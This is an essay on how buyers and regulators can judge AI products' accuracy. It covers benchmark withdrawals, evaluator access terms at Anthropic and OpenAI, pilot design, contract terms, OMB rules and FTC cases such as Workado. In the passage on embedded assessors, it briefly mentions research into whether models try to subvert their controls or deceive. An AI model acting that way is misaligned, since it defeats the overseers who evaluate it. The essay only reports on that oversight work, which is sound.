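LexisNexis told Artificial Lawyer that a significant upgrade to its product had made the analysis "out-of-date and inaccurate" (*Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study*, 2025). vLex said the legal research study was not designed for enterprise AI tools, according to Legal Tech Monitor (2025). Both reasons may be sincere, but readers can't judge either without seeing the results.

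Letting vendors withdraw makes the published scores too high, even when every product is equally good. Suppose eight products would each get 80 percent of questions right in the long run. On a test of 200 questions, luck will spread their scores by a few points. If the four vendors with the lowest scores withdraw, the other four will average about 82 percent. If the products differ in quality, the inflation will be larger. But Vals AI might have had few participants without the right to withdraw. One of its team told Artificial Lawyer that getting everyone on board had been like a major "diplomatic mission".

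### Who controls the test

Whether an evaluation is independent depends on who pays for it, who chooses the cases, who grants access, and who can stop publication. Studies are often independent in some of these respects but not others. In the Vals reports, law firms supplied the questions, but the vendors granted access and could keep their own results out. Vals AI also discloses that at least one participant in each study was its customer. In IB², no tested company had a veto, but a competitor funded the study and chose the cases.

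Payment is probably the least serious of the four if the fee is fixed in advance and the tester doesn't depend on repeat business. A vendor that chooses the cases can choose easy ones, and a vendor that grants access can supply a specially tuned version or end the test early. A veto over publication does the most damage because readers never learn which tests were withheld. The furniture shop's tester can avoid most of these problems by using the shop's own account and messages, as long as the contract doesn't ban publication.

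The biggest AI developers have recently begun to give outside evaluators much deeper access, and the terms of that access show how these controls can be negotiated. Until this autumn, the developer usually had final say over what was published. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post before publication. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review. Anthropic didn't use the veto or redact anything, and the reviewers were allowed to say so.

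Anthropic announced new terms for METR on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). OpenAI followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Embedded assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Six METR staff | Teams from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Limited to a scope agreed with each organisation |
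| Publication | METR publishes, and Anthropic has no veto | The assessors publish, but OpenAI can ask for a delay |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can remove confidential information |

Redactions are less harmful when the evaluator has the right to disclose them. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), but METR could reveal that material had been removed and whether it mattered to the findings. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar right at OpenAI, where Apollo's team of six can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

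Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the programme doesn't meet the promise, but welcomes the choice of assessors and points out that OpenAI set it up voluntarily.

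These arrangements concern risk more than product performance. Apollo Research is investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them, and Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception. Neither will measure how often a customer-service assistant gives the wrong refund deadline. Measuring that requires much less access, since an ordinary customer account and a few hundred well-chosen messages would be enough.

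### Public tests, private tests and the operator's data

If a tester publishes the questions and answers, anyone can check the grading, but the questions may end up in a model's training data. Keeping them secret means the scores stay meaningful for longer, but readers have to trust that the questions were fair and the answers right. Test questions and answers sometimes contain mistakes; Vals AI, for example, discarded a legal research question after finding an error in it.

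Testers usually compromise by releasing a sample. Vals AI published some of its questions, and Project AIR has a small public set of X-rays and a separate confidential set that it uses for scoring and can reuse on later versions. A sample shows readers what the questions are like, but it can't prove that the hidden ones are equally good. An auditor with no stake in the result could check the rest.

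Private questions also become less useful as testers use them. A vendor may store any question sent to its servers, so Stenstrom and colleagues required the providers they reached through an online marketplace to keep no data. They had also held back about 30 percent of their tasks to detect when the test had become too easy, but then used those tasks in the published comparison. They therefore have no unseen tasks left to confirm their finding that four of the seven task groups no longer distinguish between the best systems. This problem is small for the furniture shop, because its customers send new questions every day.

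The best data often belong to the company with the most to gain from a good result. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of driverless cars. US companies have to report certain crashes, but a crash count doesn't show how safe the cars are without the number of miles driven, since a larger fleet can have more crashes even if its cars are safer. One analysis used Waymo's records of 7.14 million miles to compare the crash rate of its driverless taxis with that of human drivers. Waymo's involvement made a better study possible, but it is also a reason for readers to want someone else to repeat it.

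A customer-service vendor is in a similar position. It may have millions of conversations from hundreds of shops, including cases too rare to appear in one shop's 700 questions, such as a customer who reports that a bookcase has fallen on a child. An outside tester could ask the vendor for a complete list of conversation IDs, draw a random sample, and have independent graders mark the transcripts. The tester would still depend on the vendor for a complete list, but could partly check it by asking a few shops whether their conversations are on it.

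## How buyers choose when results are missing

The furniture shop hired an outside tester. Ho and colleagues write that governments hear many promises that AI tools will save time, but rarely test those promises in their own setting.

The surveys that Ho and colleagues cite measure adoption rather than testing. McKinsey found that 78 percent of companies used AI in at least one business function in 2024, up from 55 percent a year earlier. The consultancy ICF surveyed US federal agencies in 2025 and found that 41 percent were running small pilots, 16 percent were scaling up, and 8 percent were seeing results from mature programmes. An agency running a small pilot might be conducting a careful trial, or it might only have given some staff logins.

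### Names, references and certificates

Without results, buyers can rely on the vendor's reputation, other customers' opinions and certificates. A good reputation is some evidence of quality, since a large supplier has more to lose from a bad product, but one company can sell both good and bad products. Epic was already a leading supplier of hospital records software when the first version of its sepsis model performed well below the company's own figures in outside tests.

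A reference customer is an existing customer the vendor invites buyers to contact. The vendor picks its references, as it picks its customer stories, but the buyer can at least ask them how they know the product works. Suppose one city buys a permit-checking tool after a good demonstration. A second city calls the first, hears that the staff like the tool, and buys it too. A third calls both. If later cities do the same, the vendor will have nine satisfied references by the tenth purchase without anyone having counted the tool's errors.

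Some customers who give references couldn't answer a buyer's technical questions. Kuehnert and colleagues cite a 2018 study of public records requests to 42 US agencies, which found that the agencies lacked basic information about the AI systems they were using, such as what training data the developers had used.

Agencies rely on certificates such as SOC 2 and ISO standards. For a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm examines a company's controls over the data it holds, including who can log in and whether staff lose access when they leave. ISO 27001 covers how an organisation manages information security, and the newer ISO 42001 covers how it manages its AI work. A vendor could hold all three while its chatbot gives a third of residents the wrong tax deadline. SOC 2 has an optional category for accurate processing, but an auditor who confirms that questions reach the chatbot and replies reach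 residents hasn't checked whether the replies are true.

Certificates are still worth asking for, because a leak of residents' records may do more harm than a wrong answer.

### Purchases too small to test

A buyer is sometimes right to skip formal testing. For a five-person office considering a drafting assistant at $20 per person per month, a three-month trial costs $300, and the staff will probably see within days whether the drafts are any good. A formal test with 60 hours of grading at $40 an hour would cost $2,400, twice the office's annual licence cost.

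The US government accepts this reasoning for its own purchases. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum to agencies from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), asks for precautions "proportionate to the anticipated risk". OMB's companion memorandum on purchasing, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), exempts common commercial products that include some AI, such as a word processor that suggests text.

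The argument works only if users can see the errors and the buyer can undo the purchase, and price doesn't reliably indicate either. A $20 tool that helps a caseworker decide who gets housing benefit can harm people who never find out why their applications failed, and cancelling the subscription doesn't reopen their cases. A cheap tool can also become expensive to leave once a department has moved its records into it.

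### Pilots that can end in refusal

In a pilot, some staff use the product for a limited time before the organisation decides whether to buy it. This can produce better evidence than anything the vendor supplies, because it uses the buyer's own cases and staff. But a badly planned pilot will end in a purchase almost regardless of how good the product is. Ho and colleagues describe a leading US law firm whose lawyers tried a custom-built assistant for more than a year, apparently without rigorous measures of whether it made them more productive.

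In a hypothetical city, 100 building inspectors take 60 minutes on average to write a report. A vendor offers a tool that "halves report-writing time". The city gives it to 20 volunteers, who average 48 minutes with it, and the project's sponsor announces a saving of 20 percent. But the volunteers already averaged 50 minutes before the pilot, so their times fell by only 4 percent, and the city can't tell whether the tool caused even that.

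The sponsor can also decide afterwards what counts as success. If the tool has no effect and the city tracks six unrelated measures, each as likely to rise as to fall, at least one will improve 98 percent of the time (1 − 0.5⁶), and the final report can focus on that one.

A trial in Colorado shows how misleading a pilot without a comparison group could have been. Researchers from Stanford and the state's labour department randomly assigned an AI tool that helped staff establish the facts in benefits cases. According to Ho and colleagues, the staff liked it, and the results looked better than the department's historical figures. But the tool saved no time compared with the control group. It may have made different reviewers' decisions more consistent, a possible benefit that the researchers hadn't set out to test.

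The city could run a much better pilot with the same 20 inspectors. Before it starts, the finance office would calculate how much time the tool must save to justify its price. If a licence costs $160 a month, and an inspector costs $40 an hour and writes 40 reports a month, the tool has to save 6 minutes per report to pay for itself. The city would then randomly decide, for each report, whether the inspector may use the tool, so that quick writers contribute equally to both groups.

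If writing times have a standard deviation of 30 minutes, comparing 392 reports written with the tool to 392 written without it will give a margin of error of about 4 minutes. Twenty inspectors who each write two reports a day would finish in four weeks, after some time to practise. The result could distinguish a tool that saves 12 minutes from one that saves nothing, but not one that saves 5 from one that saves 7. The city needs only about 60 reports in total to test whether the tool halves writing time, because the claimed saving is 30 minutes and the margin of error would be 15.

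The city also has to write down what results would lead it to reject the tool. It might refuse if the measured saving is under 6 minutes, or if supervisors who don't know how each report was written find more serious errors in those written with the tool. Someone who didn't propose the project should make the decision. The old way of working should stay in place until that decision is made, and the contract should lapse unless the city renews it. Otherwise, refusing means retraining staff and explaining a gap in service, which will make the city more willing to accept a mediocre result.

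### One test for 200 buyers

If 200 buyers each spend $50,000 to test the same product, they spend $10 million in total. A shared $500,000 test would cost each of them $2,500 and could be far more thorough than any of their individual tests. Even if every buyer spent another $5,000 on a local check, the total would be $1.5 million.

These savings are overstated, because many of the 200 buyers would never have tested the product. If knowing its accuracy is worth $30,000 to each buyer, none of them will pay $50,000 to test it alone, even though the information is worth $6 million to the group. Each buyer would also prefer that somebody else organise and pay for a shared test. I think the tests that never happen are a bigger loss than the duplicated ones.

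Government agencies should find sharing evaluation results easier than companies do, since they don't compete for customers. The Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies to reuse assessments of AI performance. It also told the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, to build an online library of advice on buying AI. Only the executive branch can use the library, so it won't help a city or a private hospital.

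Federal agencies may not yet be learning much from their past AI purchases. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, examines 13 AI purchases at GSA and the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs. None of the four agencies was systematically collecting lessons from its purchases, such as which contract terms on testing had worked, and officials said their policies didn't require it. Nextgov's *Agencies are missing a step to share information on better AI acquisition* (2026) quotes GAO's warning that without such lessons, future purchases might "repeat avoidable, and potentially costly, mistakes". The agencies agreed to start collecting them systematically.

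A shared test leaves some local questions open, but a buyer can answer a few of them with arithmetic instead of a new test. The invoice tool's alarms were right 28 percent of the time when 2 percent of invoices were fraudulent. At a company where 10 percent are fraudulent, they would be right 68 percent of the time, provided that the tool's sensitivity and specificity are the same on that company's invoices.

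Whether the results of a shared test carry over to a particular buyer depends on local conditions. A city can't learn from a shared test whether the tool will read its scanned permits from the 1970s, connect to its database, or suit staff who are too busy to check the output. The four health systems that tested Epic's newer sepsis model needed very different alert thresholds to catch the same share of cases. Separate tests would at least show how much results vary from place to place. Buyers could still see that variation at a lower cost by agreeing on one method and each applying it to a small sample of their own cases.

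### What to put in the contract

A buyer has the most influence before signing. The table lists what it can ask for and the details that tend to matter later.

| Demand | What the buyer gains | What the wording has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Test results with their method | Evidence before it commits | The version, the cases, the metric and who ran the test |
| Right to test and publish | Its own evidence, which others can use | Whether it may share results with hired testers, other buyers and the public |
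| Acceptance test | A chance to refuse the product before paying in full | The pass mark, and cases that the vendor hasn't seen |
| Accuracy warranty | A remedy if performance is poor later | The metric, the period, and whether the remedy is a repair, a refund or an exit |
| Notice of updates | Time to retest | Whether it covers changes to a model that the vendor rents, and whether the buyer can return to the old version |
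| Payment by result | A vendor that shares the risk | What counts as a result, and who counts |

Few vendors will agree to everything on the list, and a small buyer may have to accept a standard contract, but asking takes little effort. The law school whose licence banned testing got the ban removed in last-minute negotiations. Ho and colleagues advise buyers to refuse such bans and to treat the vendor's test materials and error analyses as part of the product.

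An acceptance test is fairer when its pass mark is somewhat below the promised accuracy. Suppose the contract promises 90 percent accuracy and the buyer checks 200 cases. If the pass mark is 180, a product that really is 90 percent accurate will fail about 44 percent of the time by chance, and the vendor will have good reason to object. If the pass mark is 172, or 86 percent, that product will pass about 97 percent of the time, while one that is only 80 percent accurate will pass about 2 percent of the time.

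### Paying by result

When payment depends on results, buyers and vendors argue over what counts as a result. Payment by result therefore doesn't make testing unnecessary, even though it is meant to leave vendors unpaid if their products don't work.

A chatbot vendor might charge $1 for each "resolved" conversation. If the chatbot ends 600 conversations without a handover but solves only 350 problems, the bill is $600 if "resolved" means ended without a handover and $350 if it means solved. Under the broader definition, the vendor also earns more when customers can't find the button that reaches a human. The buyer could refuse to pay for anyone who gets in touch again within a week, and have its own staff check a sample of conversations. The vendor might fairly object that some customers get in touch again because the buyer's help pages are wrong.

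Cognition's guarantee for its coding agent, Devin, defines the result as the dollar value of the hours that Cognition itself estimates a human engineer would have needed. Cognition covers any shortfall with credits.

Whether the customer is compensated depends heavily on the estimated hours. If a customer pays $1 million and Cognition estimates 12,000 hours at $100 an hour, the work is valued at $1.2 million and the customer gets nothing back. If that estimate is 30 percent too high, the true figure is about 9,230 hours, or $923,000, and the customer should have received $77,000. The value is also based on how long the work would have taken by hand, although the customer might never have paid an engineer to do some of it. The compensation is more use of Devin, which is worth little to a customer who has concluded that Devin doesn't work.

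Public agencies have faced this problem before. Ho and colleagues recount that when a 1993 law required federal agencies to set goals and report on them, the agencies learned to choose goals they could reliably meet. When agencies pay for performance, the Office of Management and Budget warns them to check that the metric reflects the outcome they want and that they can measure a baseline.

### What US federal agencies have to do

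OMB's two memoranda, both dated April 3, 2025, make much of this advice mandatory for federal agencies. The general one, M-25-21, sets its strictest rules for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must test it in a way that reflects the expected real-world outcomes. The agency must also write an impact assessment that compares the expected benefit with the existing process, and have someone in the agency who didn't work on the system review the assessment. After launch, it must keep monitoring the system. Agencies had a year to document all this for their existing high-impact systems, and must stop using any that don't comply.

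An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase risk or seriously impede critical operations. Small, short pilots are exempt if the officer certifies them, but the agency must still apply the precautions where feasible.

OMB's purchasing memorandum, M-25-22, applies to contracts from solicitations issued since September 30, 2025, and to renewals after that date. Agencies must test the products that vendors propose "to the greatest extent practicable", which leaves a reluctant agency room to test less. Contracts must let the agency evaluate performance regularly, for example every quarter, and vendors must provide the access and time for this. For an independent evaluation, the agency must use its own data, which must resemble real cases and be hidden from the vendor. OMB also encourages agencies to require that vendors meet a performance standard before releasing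 a new version, or return to the old version if the new one falls short.

If an agency can't inspect a system's code, model or data, memorandum M-25-21 lets it send evaluation data to the vendor and get the results back. But the agency then loses the secrecy that memorandum M-25-22 calls for, and can't safely reuse the data.

Under OMB memo M-25-22, a contract may not stop an agency from "internally disclosing" how the vendor tests its product or what the results were, but the memo doesn't mention publication. Ho and colleagues want OMB to clarify that "internal" includes outside evaluators whom the agency hires. They also suggest that Congress and OMB make bans on testing unenforceable in contracts for AI that affects rights or safety.

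Ho and colleagues regard the memoranda as the most concrete evaluation requirements in federal law, and as better than private practice. Their main criticism is that the requirements come from executive guidance, which the next administration can withdraw. They also argue that impact assessments, audits and benchmark tests can't show whether a system caused an improvement, which requires a control group like the one used in Colorado.

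Older laws on evaluation haven't filled the gap. In 2024, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) listed 26 AI uses that affected people's rights, but its evaluation plan for 2025 mentions none of them. In an earlier DHS report, a system that flags suspicious travellers and cargo beat every performance target, but the targets covered measures such as uptime and the value of narcotics seized, and none covered accuracy or false alarms. Agencies are also short of money and staff for evaluation. The Treasury has more than 100,000 employees and fewer than five full-time evaluators.

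### Whether agencies comply

The deadline for federal agencies to meet risk management requirements for high-impact AI systems passed on April 3, 2026. For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop reporters asked 28 agencies what they had done and checked the lists of AI uses that agencies must publish.

| Agency | Situation shortly after the deadline |
|---|---|
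| Labor | Reported full compliance, with one high-impact use |
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in all nine compliance fields for 90 high-impact uses, and retired or moved back four others |
| NASA | Reported proper guardrails for its one high-impact use, but listed its monitoring as unfinished and its independent review as not done |
| Energy | Reclassified two uses, both Microsoft Copilot products, as not high-impact |
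| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified one use, and had not met all the requirements for another |
| Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce, Transportation | Had posted no updated list |

The record at Veterans Affairs is encouraging, especially as its systems include tools that help to review colonoscopies and breast exams. But a completed field is only the agency's own account of what it did. Readers still need the test results to know how often a tool misses a tumour. DHS had been in a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days, though a Brookings Institution researcher told FedScoop that this was no excuse, because agencies had known the date for a year. By October, *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) still judged that DHS was falling short of even minimal transparency standards.

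Some of the difficulty is practical. All five agencies GAO interviewed had trouble with early testing and continuous evaluation, which GAO lists among six common problems in buying AI. Most of the contracts it studied predate the memoranda, so the finding doesn't measure compliance with them. FAS, a science policy group, found that earlier AI guidance, combined with the ordinary purchasing rules, made it unclear when in a purchase to do the risk assessment.

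An agency can also avoid the testing duties by deciding that a system isn't high-impact. That decision may be correct for an office assistant like Copilot, but it is more debatable in hiring. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) reports that the government's personnel office considers AI that supports the evaluation of job applicants unlikely to count as high-impact. The Small Business Administration had identified no high-impact uses by April. In September its inspector general called for better classification, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). That same month, *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026) described a report that the tax service had hundreds of uses for AI and had not yet assessed the risks of some of them.

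## What the law requires behind an accuracy claim

US federal agencies are supposed to test the AI they buy, but no general American law requires vendors to publish their test results. Advertising law requires a company to have evidence, called substantiation, for a factual claim when it makes the claim. A vendor that advertises "98 percent accurate" complies if it already has a sound test report supporting that figure, even if no customer ever sees the report.

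### A reasonable basis

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, enforces the ban on deceptive business practices in Section 5 of the FTC Act. According to comments to the agency from the advocacy group Free Press (2026), the FTC has to show that a company made a misstatement or omission that was material, meaning likely to affect a customer's choice, and that was likely to mislead customers acting reasonably. It doesn't have to show that anyone was misled.

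A company can also break the law by making a claim it had no good reason to believe, even if the claim later turns out to be true. Since a 1972 decision about a Pfizer sunburn treatment, the FTC has asked whether the advertiser had a "reasonable basis" when it made the claim. The amount of evidence required depends on the product, the type of claim, the harm if it is wrong, the benefit if it is right, the cost of testing, and what experts in the field would expect. An advertiser that mentions a level of proof, as in "clinical tests show", must have at least that much.

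The law doesn't require evidence for puffery, which is praise so vague or exaggerated that reasonable customers wouldn't take it as a statement of fact. The table shows how these rules would probably apply to five claims about AI products.

| Claim | Likely treatment | What the vendor should hold |
|---|---|---|
| "A smarter way to run your accounts department" | Puffery | Nothing |
| "Highly accurate" | Depends on context, since customers may read it as a fact if it sits beside a chart of test scores | Possibly a test |
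| "98 percent accurate" | Factual | A test of the product on the kind of material its customers have |
| "Halves report-writing time" | Factual | Timed work with and without the product |
| "Independent tests show fewer errors than our main rival" | Factual, and promises a particular kind of proof | Outsiders' tests of both products |

A survey of happy users probably wouldn't support the fourth claim. The National Advertising Division, the US advertising industry's own review body, has criticised productivity claims based on users' perceptions instead of measurements (Fleischaker, 2026, *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later*). It has also objected to demonstrations that imply better performance than the AI can consistently deliver. Its decisions aren't legally binding, but regulators and plaintiffs' lawyers cite them.

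These rules help explain why vendors in the GovAI interviews had legal worries. A vendor that changes "98 percent accurate" to "remarkably accurate" lowers its legal risk but tells buyers less.

### Workado and the 98 percent detector

Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale AI, sold a tool meant to tell whether a person or an AI had written a text. Unlimited use cost $49 a month. On its website, the company claimed 98 percent accuracy, and in places 98.3 percent, on text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard. It also said the tool had been trained on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays.

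According to the FTC's *Complaint*, the number came from a model that students in Norway, not Workado, had built for an undergraduate thesis on detecting machine-written academic text. The students had put the model online for anyone to use. They had trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. They used no blog posts, Wikipedia entries, or text from the other AI systems that Workado named.

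The students tested their model on academic text, other text and a mixture of the two, and published all the results. Workado took its 98.3 percent accuracy figure from the academic test. Its customers mostly submitted marketing copy, and Workado never tested the tool on that.

Accounts of the case disagree about how badly the tool did on non-academic text. In its April 2025 press release, the FTC gave the "accuracy rate" on general-purpose content as 53 percent and called the product no better than a coin toss. But the complaint gives two figures for this kind of text. The students' best overall accuracy, on a mix of human and AI writing, was 74.5 percent. The other figure, 53.2 percent, is the share of AI-written texts that the model recognised as AI-written, so it measures sensitivity rather than overall accuracy. Truth in Advertising's *2025 Deceptive Ad Trends* (2025) reports this second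 figure correctly.

The difference matters to anyone deciding whether to trust the tool. The arithmetic below assumes that both figures came from the same test, and that the test contained 500 human texts and 500 AI texts. The complaint doesn't establish either assumption.

| | Flagged as AI | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written texts | 266 | 234 | 500 |
| Human-written texts | 21 | 479 | 500 |

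Comparing the tool with a coin toss is fair for a marketer who wants to know whether a detector will catch AI-written copy, because the tool missed nearly half of it. But the comparison would mislead a teacher, since a coin would have flagged 250 of the human texts and the tool flagged 21. The teacher would still have a serious problem, though not the one in the press release. If 100 of 1,000 essays were AI-written, the tool would flag about 53 of those and 38 honest ones, so roughly four in ten accusations would be wrong. On either reading, the evidence fell far short of supporting the 98 percent claim.

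Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's commissioners voted 3–0 to finalize the settlement, and the *Decision and Order* became final on August 21, 2025. The order prohibits Workado from making any claim about how well its products detect AI content unless it has "competent and reliable evidence" when it makes the claim. The order defines this as tests or other expert evidence that qualified people produced objectively, using methods their profession accepts as accurate.

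Workado also has to keep the records behind any such evidence, including the test data and its source, the reasons for choosing the metric, the steps taken to keep training data out of the test, and the reasons for thinking that the test cases match how customers will use the product. These records cover nearly everything an outsider would want to know about an accuracy figure, but Workado has to produce them only if the FTC asks. The company must also email its subscribers about the settlement and file yearly compliance reports for a few years. The order normally lasts 20 years and doesn't require the company to pay anything, but each later violation could cost it up to $53,088.

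The FTC seems to have considered making Workado publish its evidence. The FTC's public notice explaining the settlement, *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), says Workado must post a statement about its evidence on its website within a day of making a claim. Neither the proposed April version of the FTC's *Decision and Order* (2025) nor the final version contains this requirement. Both still refer to a provision titled "Public Statement Regarding Competent and Reliable Evidence", a reference that is probably left over from an earlier draft.

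Two advocacy groups asked the FTC to require more of Workado. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2025) argued that ordinary customers cannot test an AI product, and wanted Workado to submit its detector to independent testing. The Center for AI and Digital Policy also asked for independent testing, and wanted Workado to publish the detector's performance on its website. The FTC declined these requests in letters dated August 22, 2025. It agreed that claims need evidence, which could include independent tests, but considered the order sufficient.

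### Hospital notes, weapons scanners and investors

Texas asked for a little more disclosure in its case against Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company that sells AI for drafting clinical summaries from patients' records. Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. The state's attorney general alleged that the figure was probably inaccurate, and settled with the company in September 2024. At least four major Texas hospitals were using the product, and Pieces had said it had produced more than 5.4 million summaries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*.

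A rate like that is hard to interpret without its denominator. If the rate is per summary, 5.4 million summaries contain fewer than 54 severe hallucinations. If it is per statement, and each summary contains 20 statements, the limit is 1,080. The rate also depends on who decides that an error is severe, and on whether anyone looks for errors or the company waits for doctors to report them.

Establishing such a low rate also requires an enormous test. For the 95 percent Wilson interval to stay below 1 in 100,000, reviewers would have to check about 384,000 cases and find no severe errors. At five minutes per case, that would take 32,000 hours. An automatic checker would be faster, but someone would have to show that it rarely misses errors.

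Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company* explains that the settlement requires Pieces to disclose what its metrics mean when it uses them in advertising. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* adds that the company can instead have an outside auditor substantiate the claim. Buyers therefore get a definition or some independent checking, but not necessarily both. Pieces told HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and believes its rate is accurate. The settlement doesn't resolve whether the rate is accurate, because the public still hasn't seen a test.

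The FTC's case against Evolv, which makes walk-through weapons scanners for schools, hospitals and stadiums, began with the scanners' failures in use. According to the FTC, Evolv claimed that its scanner would detect all weapons, ignore harmless belongings, and cut labour costs by 70 percent compared with metal detectors. In October 2022 a scanner at a school reportedly missed a seven-inch knife, which someone then used to stab a student. After officials raised the sensitivity, the false alarm rate reached 50 percent.

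The first two promises are hard to keep at the same time, because a more sensitive scanner will also flag more laptops and water bottles. A buyer would need both the detection rate and the false alarm rate at the same sensitivity setting, and a promise to detect "all weapons" includes neither.

Evolv settled in November 2024 without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement bans it from making unsupported claims, and ConsumerAffairs' *FTC sues Evolv over claims about its AI-powered security system* notes that certain schools could cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023. That remedy is more useful to customers than anything in the Workado order, because those schools can stop paying for a scanner they no longer trust.

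The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) applies a separate body of law when a company misleads investors about its AI. Its first such cases, in March 2024, were against two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, which agreed to pay a combined $400,000. The SEC found that Delphia had falsely said its AI used clients' data to choose investments. Fleischaker writes that the SEC has since made false AI claims a priority, and that investors brought several class actions over such claims in 2026. These cases protect people who invested in a company or trusted it with their savings. They may discourage false claims more broadly, but they don't provide customers with error rates.

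### The FTC's position in 2026

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the FTC to review its earlier orders and try to change any that "unduly burden AI innovation". In December 2025 the agency set aside its order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. DiResta (2026) explains in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* that the FTC no longer considered it enough that Rytr's users might deceive people, because the complaint didn't allege that Rytr itself had deceived anyone.

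The agency has kept pursuing companies for false claims about their own products. Fleischaker counts more than a dozen such cases in 2025, many over claims made to other businesses. The same standards of evidence apply to those claims, which matters here because cities, hospitals and law firms buy most of the products in question.

In August 2026 the FTC (2026) finalised orders against Cox Media Group and two other firms, which together must pay $930,000. They had sold advertisers an AI service called "Active Listening", which supposedly targeted advertisements using conversations picked up by phones and other smart devices. The FTC alleged that the service did not listen to any conversations, and that the firms were reselling email lists at a large markup. In another case, the operators of Air AI accepted an $18 million judgment over claims about earnings, refunds and the performance of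 their AI. CFO Dive reports that they will pay $50,000, because they can't afford the rest.

Neither case required anyone to measure an error rate. Of the four AI cases that DiResta describes as typical of the current approach, only Workado's depended on a test result. The FTC can show without a test set that a product lacks an advertised feature, or that customers didn't earn what a seller promised. A vendor whose tool works, but is 85 percent accurate instead of the advertised 95, is harder to pursue and may well be more common.

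In July 2026, the FTC also voted 2–0 to propose a policy statement on AI accuracy. The *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) mostly warns companies against secretly steering their systems' output away from what users expect, even to comply with a state law such as Colorado's AI Act. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, wants the agency to withdraw it, and Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, object to the government becoming "the arbiter of truth". One point in the proposal concerns performance claims. DiResta notes that wrong answers alone don't necessarily break the law, but a company may deceive customers if it misrepresents how likely wrong answers are. The statement had apparently not become final by early December.

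### Rules that make vendors state their accuracy

The European Union's AI Act goes further than American advertising law, because it requires vendors of some AI products to state how accurate the products are, even if they don't advertise it. The requirement covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, score people's creditworthiness or help decide who gets public benefits. The instructions for such a system must state its accuracy and the metrics used to measure it.

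The instructions go to the organisation that uses the system. For most standalone high-risk systems, the vendor must also put them in a public EU database, where a job applicant, researcher or rival could read them. There is an exception for systems used in policing and migration.

None of this applies yet. EU lawmakers postponed the start of the duty for standalone systems from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. For AI inside products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts, it will start on August 2, 2028.

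Many products will never have to comply because they would generally not count as high-risk, such as an invoice fraud detector, a chatbot about library opening hours or a law firm's research assistant. The Act also gives vendors a lot of choice about the metric and the test cases, so the vendors of two hiring tools could both report 90 percent after very different tests.

Since January 2025, the United States has had a disclosure rule for predictive tools that come with certified health-record software, but it is about to drop the rule. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies the software, which hospitals use for patients' records. If a certified product includes a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, its developer must give users 31 pieces of information, known as source attributes. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes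 off?* (2026) lists some of them: who built and paid for the tool, what data it learned from, how the developer validated it, and how well it performs.

The rule covered tools that came as part of certified software, and the information went to that software's users. A hospital could look up the sepsis tool it already had, but the rule gave patients, researchers and hospitals with other software no right to the same information.

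On October 28, 2026, ONC published its decision to remove the requirement. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) gives an effective date of December 27, 60 days after publication, and January 1 for some parts. Vaidya (2026) reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* that the agency scrapped 14 of the 60 certification criteria, after proposing to scrap 34. But ONC kept its plan to drop these disclosures, which it calls AI "model cards".

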